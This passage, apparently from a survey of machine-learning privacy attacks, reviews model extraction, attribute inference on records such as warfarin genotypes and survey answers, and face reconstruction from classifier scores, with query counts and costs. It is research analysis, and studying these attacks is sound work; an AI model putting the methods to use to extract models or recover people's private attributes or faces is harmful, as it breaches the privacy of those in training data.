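| Queries for one face | About 20,600 | 41,216 |
| Queries for all 40 faces | About 800,000 | 41,216 |
| Time for all 40 faces | 16 hours | About 11 hours, 10 of them spent fitting the copy |

On these figures, copying first needs about one-twentieth as many queries for all 40 faces but twice as many for a single face.

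The real advantage of copying the model is probably larger. Measuring one gradient takes 2 × 10,304 queries, almost exactly the 20,600 reported per face, but Fredrikson and colleagues needed 5.6 gradient steps on average for this model with exact gradients. If a search with measured gradients takes as many steps, one face requires about 115,000 queries. Copying the model would then take fewer queries even for one face, and less than a hundredth as many for all 40.

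Copying a model can also expose training data without a separate inversion step. Kernel logistic regression stores some training examples in the model and scores an input by its similarity to them, so an attacker who solves for the model's unknowns recovers the examples too. Tramèr and colleagues built such a model with 20 stored images of handwritten digits and recovered images that closely resembled individual originals. They then attacked a second model with 1,257 stored images, using a copy that held only ten, and recovered images that looked like the average of each class. The attacker had to know the type of model and, in the first test, the number of stored images. None of the prediction services offered this type of model at the time.

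### Deep networks

A softmax regression has no hidden layers, and the largest networks in these tests had a single layer of 20 units. Deep networks have far more unknowns, arranged in layers that the attacker can't observe separately. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov found a way to recover weights from networks made of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

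As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network's raw output is a linear function of the input. When a unit switches, the slopes of that function jump. By measuring the jump in every input direction, an attacker can recover the unit's weights up to a common factor, and further steps determine the sign. After recovering the first layer, the attacker can account for its effect and move on to the next. The researchers copied a digit-recognition network with about 100,000 weights in under an hour, using about 3 million queries, and the copy's output was never off by more than 0.00000003.

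For this attack, the attacker must know the network's architecture, send any numbers as input, and receive raw outputs calculated with 64-bit precision rather than confidence scores. Softmax by itself might not be a serious obstacle, since the logit differences calculated from scores are also linear between switches. Limited precision is a bigger problem, because scores rounded to five decimals would obscure the jumps.

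Later researchers have relaxed some of these requirements, mostly on small networks. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier attacks could not in practice get past the third layer. Its own attack copied networks with eight hidden layers of only eight units each. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) recovered both the architecture and the weights of small convolutional networks, using about 1.5 million queries for one of them.

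*Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole output vector to cope with lower precision. When a unit switches, the slopes of all the outputs jump in the same pattern, so each reply contains several measurements of the same weights. Combining them improved accuracy without extra queries, particularly with 32-bit arithmetic. But *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) concludes that attacks of this kind do not work on the larger convolutional networks it studies, which use 16-bit arithmetic. Recovering exact weights is therefore not yet a realistic first step for inverting a large face classifier, and attackers instead train surrogate models that approximate its scores.

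With enough queries, labels can reveal weights too. Carlini and colleagues' 2024 attack follows the boundary between two classes and looks for bends, which appear where a unit switches on or off. They reported extracting 935,370 parameters from an image classifier. But Ito and colleagues point out that one step of the experiments on trained models relied on white-box access. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) also found that some units almost never switch, and that the number of queries needed to switch them can grow exponentially with depth.

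Ito and colleagues have since used labels alone to copy trained deep networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of random inputs, but such agreement does not guarantee that a copy is suitable for model inversion. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) found in *Extraction meets Distillation* that a copy's predictions could agree closely with the target's even when the attack had recovered the signs of its units less accurately. An attacker who inverts a copy follows its slopes, and if those are wrong, the search could end at a different face.

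## Inferring a hidden attribute of a known person

In attribute inference, the attacker knows the true value of what the model predicts for a person, such as their income bracket or drug dose, and usually knows all their features except the hidden one. The attacker only has to test each possible value of that feature, so two queries are enough for a yes-or-no feature. The attack needs neither gradients nor a copy of the target model.

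Some researchers don't count attribute inference as model inversion. *Robust Privacy* (2026), for example, uses "model inversion" only for attacks that reconstruct representative training examples. Trying every possible value of the hidden attribute works only when there are few of them, so Fredrikson and colleagues needed a different method for faces in 2015.

### The warfarin case

*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014), the warfarin study mentioned earlier, introduced the attack. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little leaves a patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, affect the right dose, and the researchers tried to infer which variant of each a patient had.

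The attack combines the model's predictions with the published statistics on its errors and on how common each feature value is. Write *v* for a candidate value of the missing feature, $x_v$ for the record completed with it, and *y* for the true outcome. If only one feature is missing, the attacker chooses the *v* with the largest weight

$$w(v) = \pi(y, f(x_v)) \cdot p(v)$$

The first factor, the error model, is the probability that the true outcome is *y* when the model predicts $f(x_v)$. The second, the prior, is the share of people who have the value *v*. Statisticians call this a maximum a posteriori rule because it picks the most probable value given the evidence.

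Suppose a patient takes 25 mg a week and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 mg. VKORC1 has three variants, to which this example assigns invented frequencies and predictions:

| Variant | Share of patients | Predicted dose | Fit to 25 mg | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 0.3 | 45 mg | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| A/G | 0.5 | 35 mg | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| A/A | 0.2 | 22 mg | 0.93 | 0.19 |

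A/A fits the dose best, but the attacker guesses A/G because it is so much more common. For a patient on 20 mg, the attacker would guess A/A.

If other features are missing too, the attacker adds up the weights of every record that contains *v* and agrees with the known features:

$$w(v) = \sum_{x'} \pi(y, f(x')) \prod_i p_i(x'_i)$$

Multiplying the priors $p_i$ treats the features as independent. Fredrikson and colleagues justified this as the least biased assumption for an attacker who knows only how common each value is, and under that assumption no other rule makes fewer mistakes on average. But real features are often linked. If a variant is more common in some populations than in others, an attacker who knows the patient's race should use a different prior.

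The researchers trained a linear regression model on 2,644 patients from an international data set. Always guessing the most common VKORC1 variant was right for 36% of patients, while the attack was right for up to 58%. A model trained directly on the private data to predict the variant was only about five percentage points more accurate than the attack. For CYP2C9, neither the attack nor the directly trained model was more accurate than always guessing the most common variant, which was right about 75% of the time. The researchers concluded that linear models cannot predict CYP2C9 variants well, and an attack on a linear model has the same limitation.

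### Decision trees on BigML

In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues tried the rule on two decision trees that BigML users had published. One was trained on a survey by the news site FiveThirtyEight about how Americans like their steak, which also asked whether people had ever cheated on a partner. The other used the General Social Survey, a long-running study of US residents, to predict how happy people were in their marriages. The sensitive question in that survey was whether respondents had watched an X-rated film in the past year.

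Precision is the share of the attack's "yes" guesses that were right, and recall is the share of real "yes" answers that it found:

| Attack | Steak survey: precision | Steak survey: recall | General Social Survey: precision | General Social Survey: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 85.7% | 21.1% | 38.8% | 1.0% |
| White-box, with training counts | 100% | 21.1% | 100% | 0.7% |

The steak survey had only 332 usable records. Its percentages correspond to the black-box attack guessing "yes" 14 times and being right 12 times, which means it found 12 of the about 57 people who had admitted cheating. The white-box attack also found 12, and its perfect precision reflects only two fewer wrong guesses. On the General Social Survey, the black-box attack was less accurate overall (80.0%) than always guessing "no" (82.0%).

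The white-box attack used the number of training records that followed each path through the tree. BigML revealed these counts only for trees that users could download, so the 100% figures are not evidence of how well an attack works with confidence scores alone.

The black-box figures don't measure the value of confidence scores either, because that attack used only the predicted label, the published priors and a confusion matrix. The confusion matrix shows how often the model gives each label to people in each true class.

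### Choosing by confidence score

In *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?*, Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues (2022) designed an attack that uses the confidence scores and needs neither priors nor a confusion matrix. The attacker still has to know the person's other features, the true outcome and the possible values of the missing feature. The researchers reasoned that a model trained on the true record is more likely to predict the outcome correctly, and with higher confidence, when the attacker fills in the true value.

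If exactly one candidate value for the hidden attribute produces the correct prediction, the attacker chooses that value. If several do, the attacker chooses the one whose prediction has the highest confidence score. If none does, the attacker chooses the one whose wrong prediction has the lowest confidence score.

Suppose the attacker knows that a person earns over $50,000 and wants to know whether they are married. With invented scores, the cases look like this:

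| Correct predictions | Reply for "married" | Reply for "single" | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Over $50,000 (0.70) | Under $50,000 (0.60) | Married |
| Both | Over $50,000 (0.91) | Over $50,000 (0.78) | Married |
| Neither | Under $50,000 (0.55) | Under $50,000 (0.83) | Married |

With two classes, all three cases amount to choosing the value that gives the true outcome the higher score. In the last row, the score for "over $50,000" is 0.45 with "married" and 0.17 with "single". With more classes, the two methods can give different answers because the attack uses only the highest-scoring label's score.

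Mehnaz and colleagues also built a label-only version. The attacker collects the records for which exactly one value of the hidden feature gives the correct prediction, and assumes this value is the true one. The attacker then trains a second model on these records to predict the hidden feature from the known features and outcome, and applies it to everyone. This version needs no confidence scores, but it needs the known features and outcomes of many people in the training data instead of just one.

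They tested both versions on models that they trained with BigML. Besides the two surveys, they used Adult, a standard set of US census records for predicting whether someone earns over $50,000. They removed its "relationship" column, because entries such as "husband" would have given away the answer. The table shows the share of correct guesses against decision trees:

| Hidden feature | Always guessing the commonest value | The 2014 rule | Confidence-score attack | Label-only attack |
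|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marital status (Adult) | 52.0% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 70.1% |
| Watched an X-rated film (General Social Survey) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 61.3% | 48.2% |
| Age group, four options (steak survey) | 28.1% | 28.1% | 47.1% | 40.2% |

Mehnaz and colleagues argue that accuracy is misleading when one answer is rare, since always guessing "no" on the General Social Survey is 80.2% accurate but finds nobody who answered "yes". Their confidence-score attack found 49% of the people who had answered "yes", but only 25.4% of its "yes" guesses were right, compared with 19.8% for random guessing. Against a neural network trained on the same survey, 22.6% of its "yes" guesses were right. An attacker could not safely conclude anything about an individual from such a guess.

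The scores made almost no difference on Adult, where labels alone did as well, but they added seven points for age group.

The attack needs few queries when only one feature is missing. On Adult, it took two per person, or 70,444 for all 35,222 people in the training data. Each further unknown feature multiplies the number of queries, because the attacker has to try every combination of values. The total rose to 986,216 when the attacker also didn't know each person's occupation, and passed 118 million when capital gains were unknown too. The label-only attack avoids this growth because its second model can work with incomplete records. On Adult, it performed about as well when nine of the known features were missing.

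The nine features mattered so little because the attacks relied mostly on income. Of the 8,773 people who earned over $50,000, the confidence-score attack guessed "married" for 8,678. Of the 26,449 who earned less, it guessed "single" for all but 230. Guessing "married" for every high earner and "single" for everyone else would have been right 70.1% of the time, compared with 70.3% for the attack. The label-only attack on the neural network made exactly those guesses.

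### The imputation objection

Anyone with census figures could work out that high earners are more often married. Statisticians have studied imputation, the practice of filling in missing values from such patterns, since the 1970s. If an attacker could infer the attribute equally well by imputation alone, it is hard to blame the prediction service for the leak.

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, tested this directly. They gave one attacker access to a model and another attacker the same background data but no model. Their target models were neural networks, each trained on 50,000 records. One predicted income from US census data, and the other predicted which of 100 surgical procedures a Texas hospital patient had undergone. The researchers compared the attack of Mehnaz and colleagues with imputation, and also tried a combined attack that multiplied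 the imputed probability of each value by the model's score for the true outcome. The share of correct guesses was:

| Hidden feature | Always guessing the commonest value | Imputation | Confidence-score attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (census) | 52% | 59% | 63% | 64% |
| Race (census) | 78% | 82% | 6% | 83% |
| Gender (hospital) | 62% | 66% | 59% | 68% |
| Ethnicity (hospital) | 72% | 72% | 60% | 74% |

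The confidence-score attack beat imputation only for gender in the census data. It failed badly on race, which has seven possible values, because it does not account for how rare each value is. The combined attack was one to five points better than imputation, which Jayaraman and Evans did not consider a significant extra risk.

They also objected to average accuracy as a measure. A privacy attacker may care less about being right for everyone than about finding some people who certainly have a rare, sensitive value. So they had each attacker pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic out of 10,000, of whom about 28% were. They also varied the number of complete records that the attacker had from the same source:

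| Attacker | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, no model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Confidence scores alone | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Imputation combined with scores | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Imputation combined with white-box access | 64% | 51% | 50% |

Picking patients by confidence scores alone worked no better than picking them at random. The scores helped a little when the attacker had few records, although most of the gains across the experiments were within the margin of error. White-box access helped much more. It let the attacker look inside the network for the ten units whose activity was most closely linked to the sensitive value.

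Even the white-box attack could expose patients whose records were not in the training data. Jayaraman and Evans removed the records of the most exposed patients, about 39 on average, and retrained the model, yet about 23 of them remained exposed. The model had learned a pattern that held for the whole population, so withholding their data would not have protected these patients.

Researchers disagree about whether this is a privacy problem. Some argue that it is not, because learning population patterns is simply science. Jayaraman and Evans accept this where the patterns are already public, since releasing the model adds no risk. They argue that where the patterns are not public, a model that reveals them can help an attacker harm an individual, and that the harm is the same to that person whether or not their own record was used to train the model.

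In the warfarin results, the directly trained model that outperformed the attack was itself a form of imputation, although it was trained on the private data that a real attacker would lack. The baseline for the attack's 22-point gain was guessing from how common each variant was, not imputation from good patient records.

### Attackers without good statistics

Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, reply that this statistician is unrealistic because an outsider is unlikely to obtain records that closely match the private data, both overall and within each group. They call imputation with perfectly matched records "ideal" and imputation with imperfectly matched records "practical", and argue that beating practical imputation is enough to show that an attack demonstrates a leak.

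They tested this on Adult by giving the imputing attacker records with the wrong balance of married and single people. When the share of the value they tracked was 10% or 20%, instead of the true 52%, imputation did worse than the attacks of Mehnaz and colleagues, however many records the attacker had. It did better only when the share was close to the true one. This is a weak test, because an attacker could look up the national marriage rate and correct such a large error. In a more realistic test, the attacker's records had the right link between marriage and income overall but not within each occupation. The attacks of Mehnaz and colleagues then did better than practical imputation in three of the five occupations where the link was stronger than average.

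Kabir and colleagues also found that an attacker can use confidence scores, but not labels alone, to work out whose hidden features are easiest to guess. If most high earners in some occupation are married, the model tends to give "high income" a higher score when the attacker fills in "married" rather than "single". The stronger the link between marriage and income, the larger the gap between the two scores, and the attacker can measure this gap without knowing whether anyone is married.

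To compare groups, the attacker keeps the records whose income the model predicts correctly whether "married" or "single" is filled in. For each group, the attacker plots each record's confidence score with "married" against its score with "single", then fits one line through the high earners and another through the low earners. A wide angle between the lines indicates that income reveals a lot about marital status in that group.

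On Adult, choosing the most exposed tenth of the records by occupation raised the share of correct guesses from 70.0% to 81.6%. Choosing by four features together raised it to 86.7%. Ideal imputation, with its own targets chosen in the same two ways, reached 81.5% and 77.9%, and practical imputation reached 65.2% and 68.7%. These figures suggest scores can help an attacker decide which guesses to trust. But they may overstate the leak, because in a group where nearly everyone is married, always guessing "married" would also be right most of the time.

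The same study reports 100% accuracy for the most exposed 1% of hospital patients. However, the researchers had sampled records from the hospital data and a second census data set to create groups with stronger and weaker links. They did not do this with the Adult data set, so it is a better guide to what an attacker would find in practice.

### Patterns and memorised records

Later researchers have largely accepted that they need a baseline. *DeSIA* (2025) calls the problem the "imputation issue" and notes that recent studies address it by comparing guesses made with and without the model. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), which concerns disguised versions of customers' data, counts only the improvement over a guesser who lacks that data. It also requires the improvement to be statistically significant compared with results on shuffled labels.

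*Uncovering Memorization in Timeseries Imputation models* (2026) compares the target model with an otherwise identical model trained on other data. Both models learn the general patterns, so if the target gives better guesses about its own training records, it has probably memorised something about them. Comparing guesses made with the target to guesses made without any model would also count the general patterns as a leak.

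The older studies made a similar check by testing their attacks on people whose records the model had never seen. In the warfarin study, the attack was only about three points more accurate for patients in the training data. On the Adult dataset, Mehnaz and colleagues' attacks worked equally well on people outside the training data, which fits the finding that the attacks relied mainly on income.

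The steak survey gave stronger signs of memorisation. When Fredrikson and colleagues trained trees on random halves of the survey, their attacks were far more precise for people in the training half. Mehnaz and colleagues' tree correctly labelled 96% of the 331 people it was trained on. For 75 of them, only one age group led the tree to predict the correct steak preference, and that was the person's real age group in 72 cases. The survey was too small for Mehnaz and colleagues to set aside people for comparison.

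## Reconstructing a class by searching for high scores

An attacker can try both answers to a yes-or-no question but can't try every possible picture. A greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 brightness levels has $256^{4096}$ possible versions. In class reconstruction, the attacker instead uses the score as a guide and searches for a picture that makes it as high as possible. For a target class *y*, such as person 17, the aim is to find

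$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in [0,1]^d} f_y(x)$$

The attacker is looking for the image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, that gets the highest score for person 17. There is no practical way to calculate this image directly for a neural network, so the attacker starts with a candidate image and keeps searching for ones that score higher.

### The face attack of 2015

Fredrikson and colleagues tried this on a public set of 400 black-and-white photographs, ten for each of 40 people. Each photograph had 10,304 pixels. They trained three classifiers on seven photographs per person and kept the other three for testing.

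The attack starts from an image whose pixels are all zero and follows the gradient of the person's score for up to 5,000 steps, stopping early if 100 steps bring no improvement. With white-box access, and so exact gradients, the average results were:

| Classifier | Hidden layers | Error rate | Steps per face | Time per face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | None | 7.5% | 5.6 | 1.4 seconds |
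| Multilayer perceptron | One, with 3,000 units | 4.2% | 3,096 | About 21 minutes |
| Stacked denoising autoencoder | Two, with 1,000 and 300 units | 3.3% | 4,728 | About 11 minutes |

The softmax regression was quick to invert because it has one weight per pixel for each person. The gradient of a person's logit is that person's weights, which already form a rough picture, so a few steps are enough to copy it onto the blank image. The other two classifiers contain no such picture because their hidden layers combine the pixels before the final scores.

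For the autoencoder, the researchers searched over the values in the network's first hidden layer instead of over pixels. After each step they converted the result into a picture, removed noise, sharpened it and converted it back. Only an attacker with white-box access can do this.

The researchers hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to test whether people could recognise the reconstructed faces. Each worker saw a reconstruction and five photographs, and either picked the person they thought matched or answered that none did. In 80% of the tasks, one of the five photographs showed the right person, and that photograph was not in the training data.

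Workers gave the right answer 75% of the time for the softmax regression, compared with just under 20% for random guessing. When the right person was present, they picked that person up to 87% of the time. The best-known figure, close to 95%, covers only "skilled" workers, who had completed at least five tasks with at least 75% accuracy. Selecting accurate workers raises the figure, so the results for all workers are a better guide. The other two classifiers produced blurrier faces, but workers still did at least twice as well as chance.

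These human results all come from white-box reconstructions. The researchers also attacked the softmax regression using gradients measured from confidence scores, and saw no difference between the resulting faces and the white-box ones. The human results therefore probably hold for confidence-only access to that classifier. For the other two classifiers, the researchers only estimated how long the attack would take.

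They also described a variant for an attacker who has a blurred photograph and wants to know who is in it. The blurred picture guides the search, and the attacker compares the sharpened result with known faces. The attack can identify the person only if the classifier's training data included them.

### The cost without exact gradients

At 70 milliseconds per query, measuring one gradient takes 24 minutes. The perceptron's 3,096 steps would therefore take 52 days and the autoencoder's 4,728 steps 79 days, which matches the researchers' estimate of 50 to 80 days. The autoencoder figure is rough because its step count comes from the white-box search of the hidden layer, and a search over pixels could need more or fewer steps.

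The softmax regression's 5.6 steps would require about 115,000 queries. At 70 milliseconds each, these would take more than two hours, but the researchers reported about a minute, or roughly half a millisecond per query. The 70-millisecond figure presumably applies only to the two larger networks.

An attacker could shorten these times by sending queries in parallel, since the 20,608 queries for one gradient don't depend on each other's answers, but the total number of queries would stay the same. Reconstructing one face from the perceptron would take about 64 million queries, which would have cost about $32,000 at Google's minimum price in 2016, compared with $58 for one face from the softmax regression.

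### Searching among generated faces

Zhang and colleagues replaced the search over pixels with a search over a generator's latent vectors. If *G* is the generator and *z* a latent vector, the aim becomes

$$z^* = \arg\max_{z} f_y(G(z))$$

and the reconstruction is the image $G(z^*)$. An attacker with confidence-only access sends each $G(z)$ to the service and reads the score.

StyleGAN2, a widely used face generator, has a latent vector of 512 numbers, so measuring a gradient at two queries per number would take 1,024 queries. Measuring it directly over the 196,608 numbers in a 256 by 256 pixel colour image would take 393,216.

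In *Breaking the Black-Box*, Liu, Jiang and Lin (2024) show how much the search depends on staying among realistic faces. In their experiment, StyleGAN2's mapping network turned 512 latent numbers into 7,168 style values, and a second network turned those values into an image. Attack accuracy was 77.86% when they searched over the latent numbers, but 0.03% when they searched over the style values directly.

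The shorter list probably helped, but it doesn't explain the whole difference. Liu and colleagues report that a direct search over styles can find images that the target model scores highly but the evaluation classifier doesn't recognise. These images come from combinations of styles that the mapping network would never produce. Searching over latent vectors prevents this because every candidate passes through the mapping network.

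### How MIRROR and RLB-MI use the score

The two best-known attacks with confidence-only access do not measure gradients. The 2022 paper *Mirror Model Inversion for Deep Learning Network with High Fidelity* introduced MIRROR, which uses a StyleGAN generator trained on public faces. An attacker without gradients runs a genetic search, a method modelled on breeding. The attacker generates a batch of faces, reads their scores for the target person and keeps the style values that produced the highest-scoring faces. The attacker then combines these values and changes some at random to produce the next batch. MIRROR also clips style values that stray too far from those the generator normally uses.

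A genetic search depends mainly on which candidates scored higher. Han and colleagues' RLB-MI attack makes more use of the scores themselves. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. Here an action is a latent vector, and the reward comes from the confidence scores.

Each attempt starts with a random latent vector *s*. The agent responds with a vector *a*, and the attack moves to a point between them:

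$$s' = \alpha s + (1 - \alpha)a$$

The setting α controls how much of the random starting point remains. A high value gives more varied faces but lower attack accuracy. In their main experiments, Han and colleagues set α to 0 and allowed one move per attempt, so *s′* was simply the agent's choice. Write *p* for the resulting image's score for the target person and *q* for the highest score of anyone else. With their other settings, the reward then simplifies to

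$$R = 4\log p + 8\log \max(10^{-7},\ p - q)$$

Because of the logarithm, raising *p* from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds as much to the first term as raising it from 0.1 to 1. This matters early on, when a random face may have a tiny score for the target person. The second term rewards a clear lead over everyone else, and the small constant avoids taking the logarithm of zero or a negative number. Some invented scores show the effect:

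| Score for the target person | Highest other score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | −144.6 |
| 0.03 | 0.10 | −143.0 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | −28.8 |
| 0.30 | 0.01 | −14.7 |

The second image gets a slightly higher reward than the first, although both would get the same label. The last two images have the same score for the target person, but the reward is higher for the one that doesn't also resemble somebody else.

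The learning method, soft actor-critic, trains another network to predict the reward for each choice and uses those predictions to improve the agent. The attacker can compute gradients through this prediction network, which partly makes up for not having the target model's gradients. Attack accuracy was 0.793 with soft actor-critic, compared with 0.677 and 0.380 with two alternatives.

Han and colleagues trained a new agent for each target person, using 40,000 attempts. With α at 0, each attempt requires scoring only one image, so reconstructing one person takes about 40,000 queries. At $0.001 per query, the low end of the commercial prices that Li and colleagues quoted, this would cost $40 per person, or $40,000 for all 1,000 people in the running example.

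### Results on celebrity faces

Han and colleagues tested the attacks on three networks trained on the photographs of 1,000 people from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. They also tested KED-MI, a white-box attack that uses the target model to help train its generator. The attack accuracies were:

| Target model | MIRROR | RLB-MI | KED-MI (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.413 | 0.659 | 0.703 |
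| ResNet-152 | 0.570 | 0.804 | 0.765 |
| Face.evoLVe | 0.530 | 0.793 | 0.741 |

RLB-MI beat the white-box attack on two of the three networks. The two attacks used different generators as well as different searches, so this doesn't show that exact gradients are useless. Han and colleagues ran MIRROR with the same generator as RLB-MI to make the comparison fair, but its inventors had designed it for StyleGAN, so the results may understate it. Even so, scores don't guarantee a better attack, because a label-only attack reached 0.721 on Face.evoLVe, well above MIRROR.

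More attempts didn't always make RLB-MI more accurate. On two smaller datasets, attack accuracy peaked at 36,000 attempts for FaceScrub (200 people) and 25,000 for PubFig83 (50 people), then fell. Han and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting. A real attacker would have no evaluation classifier to show when to stop.

They also concluded that more accurate classifiers leak more, because RLB-MI did worst on VGG16, the least accurate of the three. Other results don't follow this pattern. In the 2015 study, the most accurate classifier gave the blurriest reconstructed faces. Liu and colleagues attacked three networks whose accuracy on CelebA was between 85% and 87%, and the attack's accuracy ranged from 65% to 78%.

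### When the public photographs don't match

In the results above, the generator's training photographs came from CelebA too, although they showed different people. Han and colleagues repeated the tests with generators trained on 30,000 images from FFHQ, a collection of faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr. All the target models in this comparison were Face.evoLVe networks:

| Private photographs | RLB-MI, same collection | RLB-MI, FFHQ | KED-MI, same collection | KED-MI, FFHQ |
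|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 1,000 people | 0.793 | 0.433 | 0.741 | 0.427 |
| FaceScrub, 200 people | 0.475 | 0.385 | 0.400 | 0.285 |
| PubFig83, 50 people | 0.420 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

On CelebA, RLB-MI lost nearly half its attack accuracy. KED-MI lost almost as much despite its white-box access, so the drop comes mainly from the generator, not the lack of gradients. Han and colleagues suggest several causes, including differences between the datasets in face cropping and alignment, age and gender, and lighting and background. An attacker could correct the cropping after learning what format the service expects, but would have more trouble matching the people.

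The drop on PubFig83 was small, from 0.420 to 0.400. With one reconstruction per person, that would be a drop from 21 to 20 of the 50 people. The matched photographs for that test showed only 33 people, so the greater variety in FFHQ may have made up for the poorer match.

Liu and colleagues designed their attack, CG-MI, for this situation. The attacker needs to know the model's task and downloads a StyleGAN2 generator already trained on public face images. The search draws candidate latent vectors from a normal distribution, ranks them by their scores, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones.

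With a generator trained on FFHQ, the attack accuracies against a ResNet-18 classifier were:

| Attack | Access | CelebA | FaceScrub |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLB-MI | Confidence-only | 29.25% | 33.28% |
| CG-MI | Confidence-only | 77.86% | 90.92% |
| PPA | White-box | 88.28% | 98.32% |

Plug & Play Attacks (PPA) also searches StyleGAN2 but follows exact gradients, and it leads CG-MI by 7 to 10 points. Because PPA and CG-MI use the same kind of generator, this gap indicates what white-box access adds better than the comparison between RLB-MI and KED-MI does.

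Most of CG-MI's lead over RLB-MI seems to come from its generator, which is free to download, rather than from its new search method. Liu and colleagues ran RLB-MI with an older, simpler generator, enlarged to produce 256 by 256 images. When they put a generator of this older type into CG-MI, its attack accuracy on CelebA fell to 32.80%, close to RLB-MI's 29.25%.

Attack accuracy also depended on how the attack used the scores. Replacing the usual logarithm of the target score with a formula called Poincaré loss raised attack accuracy from 62.77% to 77.86%. To check the finished images, the attack scaled, stretched and flipped 200 candidates per person and kept the 50 whose scores remained highest. Without this check, attack accuracy was 72.79%. An image that scores highly only because of a quirk in the target model is likely to lose its score after small changes, so the check lets an attacker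 reject poor candidates without an evaluation classifier.

CG-MI still depends on public photographs that resemble the private ones. Attack accuracy fell to 24.42% on CelebA and 59.16% on FaceScrub with a generator trained on MetFaces, a collection of faces from museum artworks.

### Other learned searches

Bao, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Black-Box Model Inversion Attack with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, search for a range of suitable latent vectors instead of a single best one, describing the range by a mean and a spread for each latent number. One agent adjusts the means and another adjusts the spreads, with rewards based on the logarithm of the target score. The attack tests each agent's change separately so that neither is rewarded for the other's improvement. The attacker can draw many different faces from the resulting range. Bao and colleagues report a success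 rate on CelebA up to 33.6% higher than earlier attacks with confidence-only access. Like RLB-MI, the attack needs a generator trained on public photographs.

Shou (2025) aimed mainly to save queries in *PPO-MI*, which uses a different reinforcement learning method. The paper reports an attack accuracy of 79.7% on CelebA with 20,000 queries, compared with 76.3% for RLB-MI with 40,000. These figures are hard to rely on. The text gives 79.7% for VGG16, but one table gives 72.6% for that network and 79.7% for Face.evoLVe. The paper also gives its own budget as 40,000 attempts in one place, and omits the results for attacking CelebA with a generator trained on FFHQ.

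PPO-MI's reward is also odd for an attack that can read scores, because it depends only on the predicted labels and doesn't distinguish a score of 0.02 from one of 0.03. The agent earns 2 points for each of two images labeled as the target person, plus 8β points if the two labels differ. Two correct images therefore earn 4 points, while one correct and one wrong image earn 2 + 8β. If β is above 0.25, the agent earns more by getting one of them wrong. Shou doesn't give the value of β.

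### Face recognition without classes

All these attacks target classifiers with a fixed list of people. In *DiffMI*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that such attacks are poorly suited to real face recognition, because the operator would have to retrain the classifier whenever someone joined or left. Modern systems usually convert each face into an embedding, a list of perhaps 512 numbers, and compare it with stored embeddings. They can enrol a new person without retraining, and the people at risk need not be in the training data. The objection applies to the running example too, although companies can still use the services described earlier to train classifiers with one class per person.

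A search for high scores also works against face recognition systems, using similarity to the victim in place of a class score. In *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct colour faces from similarity scores alone. They represent each candidate as a combination of eigenfaces, the main patterns of variation in a set of face photographs. The search adjusts the strength of each pattern instead of individual pixels, so the eigenfaces act as a very simple generator.

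The attacker in DiffMI has more information. Even in the black-box test, the attacker has the victim's embedding, perhaps from a data leak, and can query the model for how similar a new image is to it. The attack uses a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into a picture. The attack tests 1,000 prepared starting points and refines the most promising ones.

This generator's latent vector has 196,608 numbers, as many as the image it produces. The generator makes the faces realistic but doesn't reduce the size of the search, so the attack needs many queries. After 20,000 queries, a separate recognition model could recognise 40% of the people. Further queries helped, but the gains were small beyond 100,000. Of the three search methods Wang and colleagues tried in this test, only the one that made very fine changes worked.

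The DiffMI paper also found that a higher score eventually stops indicating a better face. Once the similarity passed about 0.98, raising it further brought almost no gain on the target model and made the face less recognisable to other models. DiffMI therefore stops at a limit based on the highest similarity between real photographs of the same person.

### Finding a class that a model was made to forget

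A search can reveal which class a provider has removed from a model, even if it never produces a recognisable picture. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) use it for this purpose in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*. Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular training data from a trained model, for example after a person asks a company to delete their data. If person 17's class had been removed from the face classifier, an attacker who discovered this could infer that person 17 had probably asked for deletion.

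The attacker sees only the updated model's confidence scores and has no public photographs. For each class, a genetic search starts from random pixels and tries to raise the class's score. The resulting images look like noise, but classes the model has retained usually reach high scores, while a forgotten class tends to stay lower. The attack flags any class whose best score is well below the average. Besides the shapes and scores, it needs only the range of pixel values.

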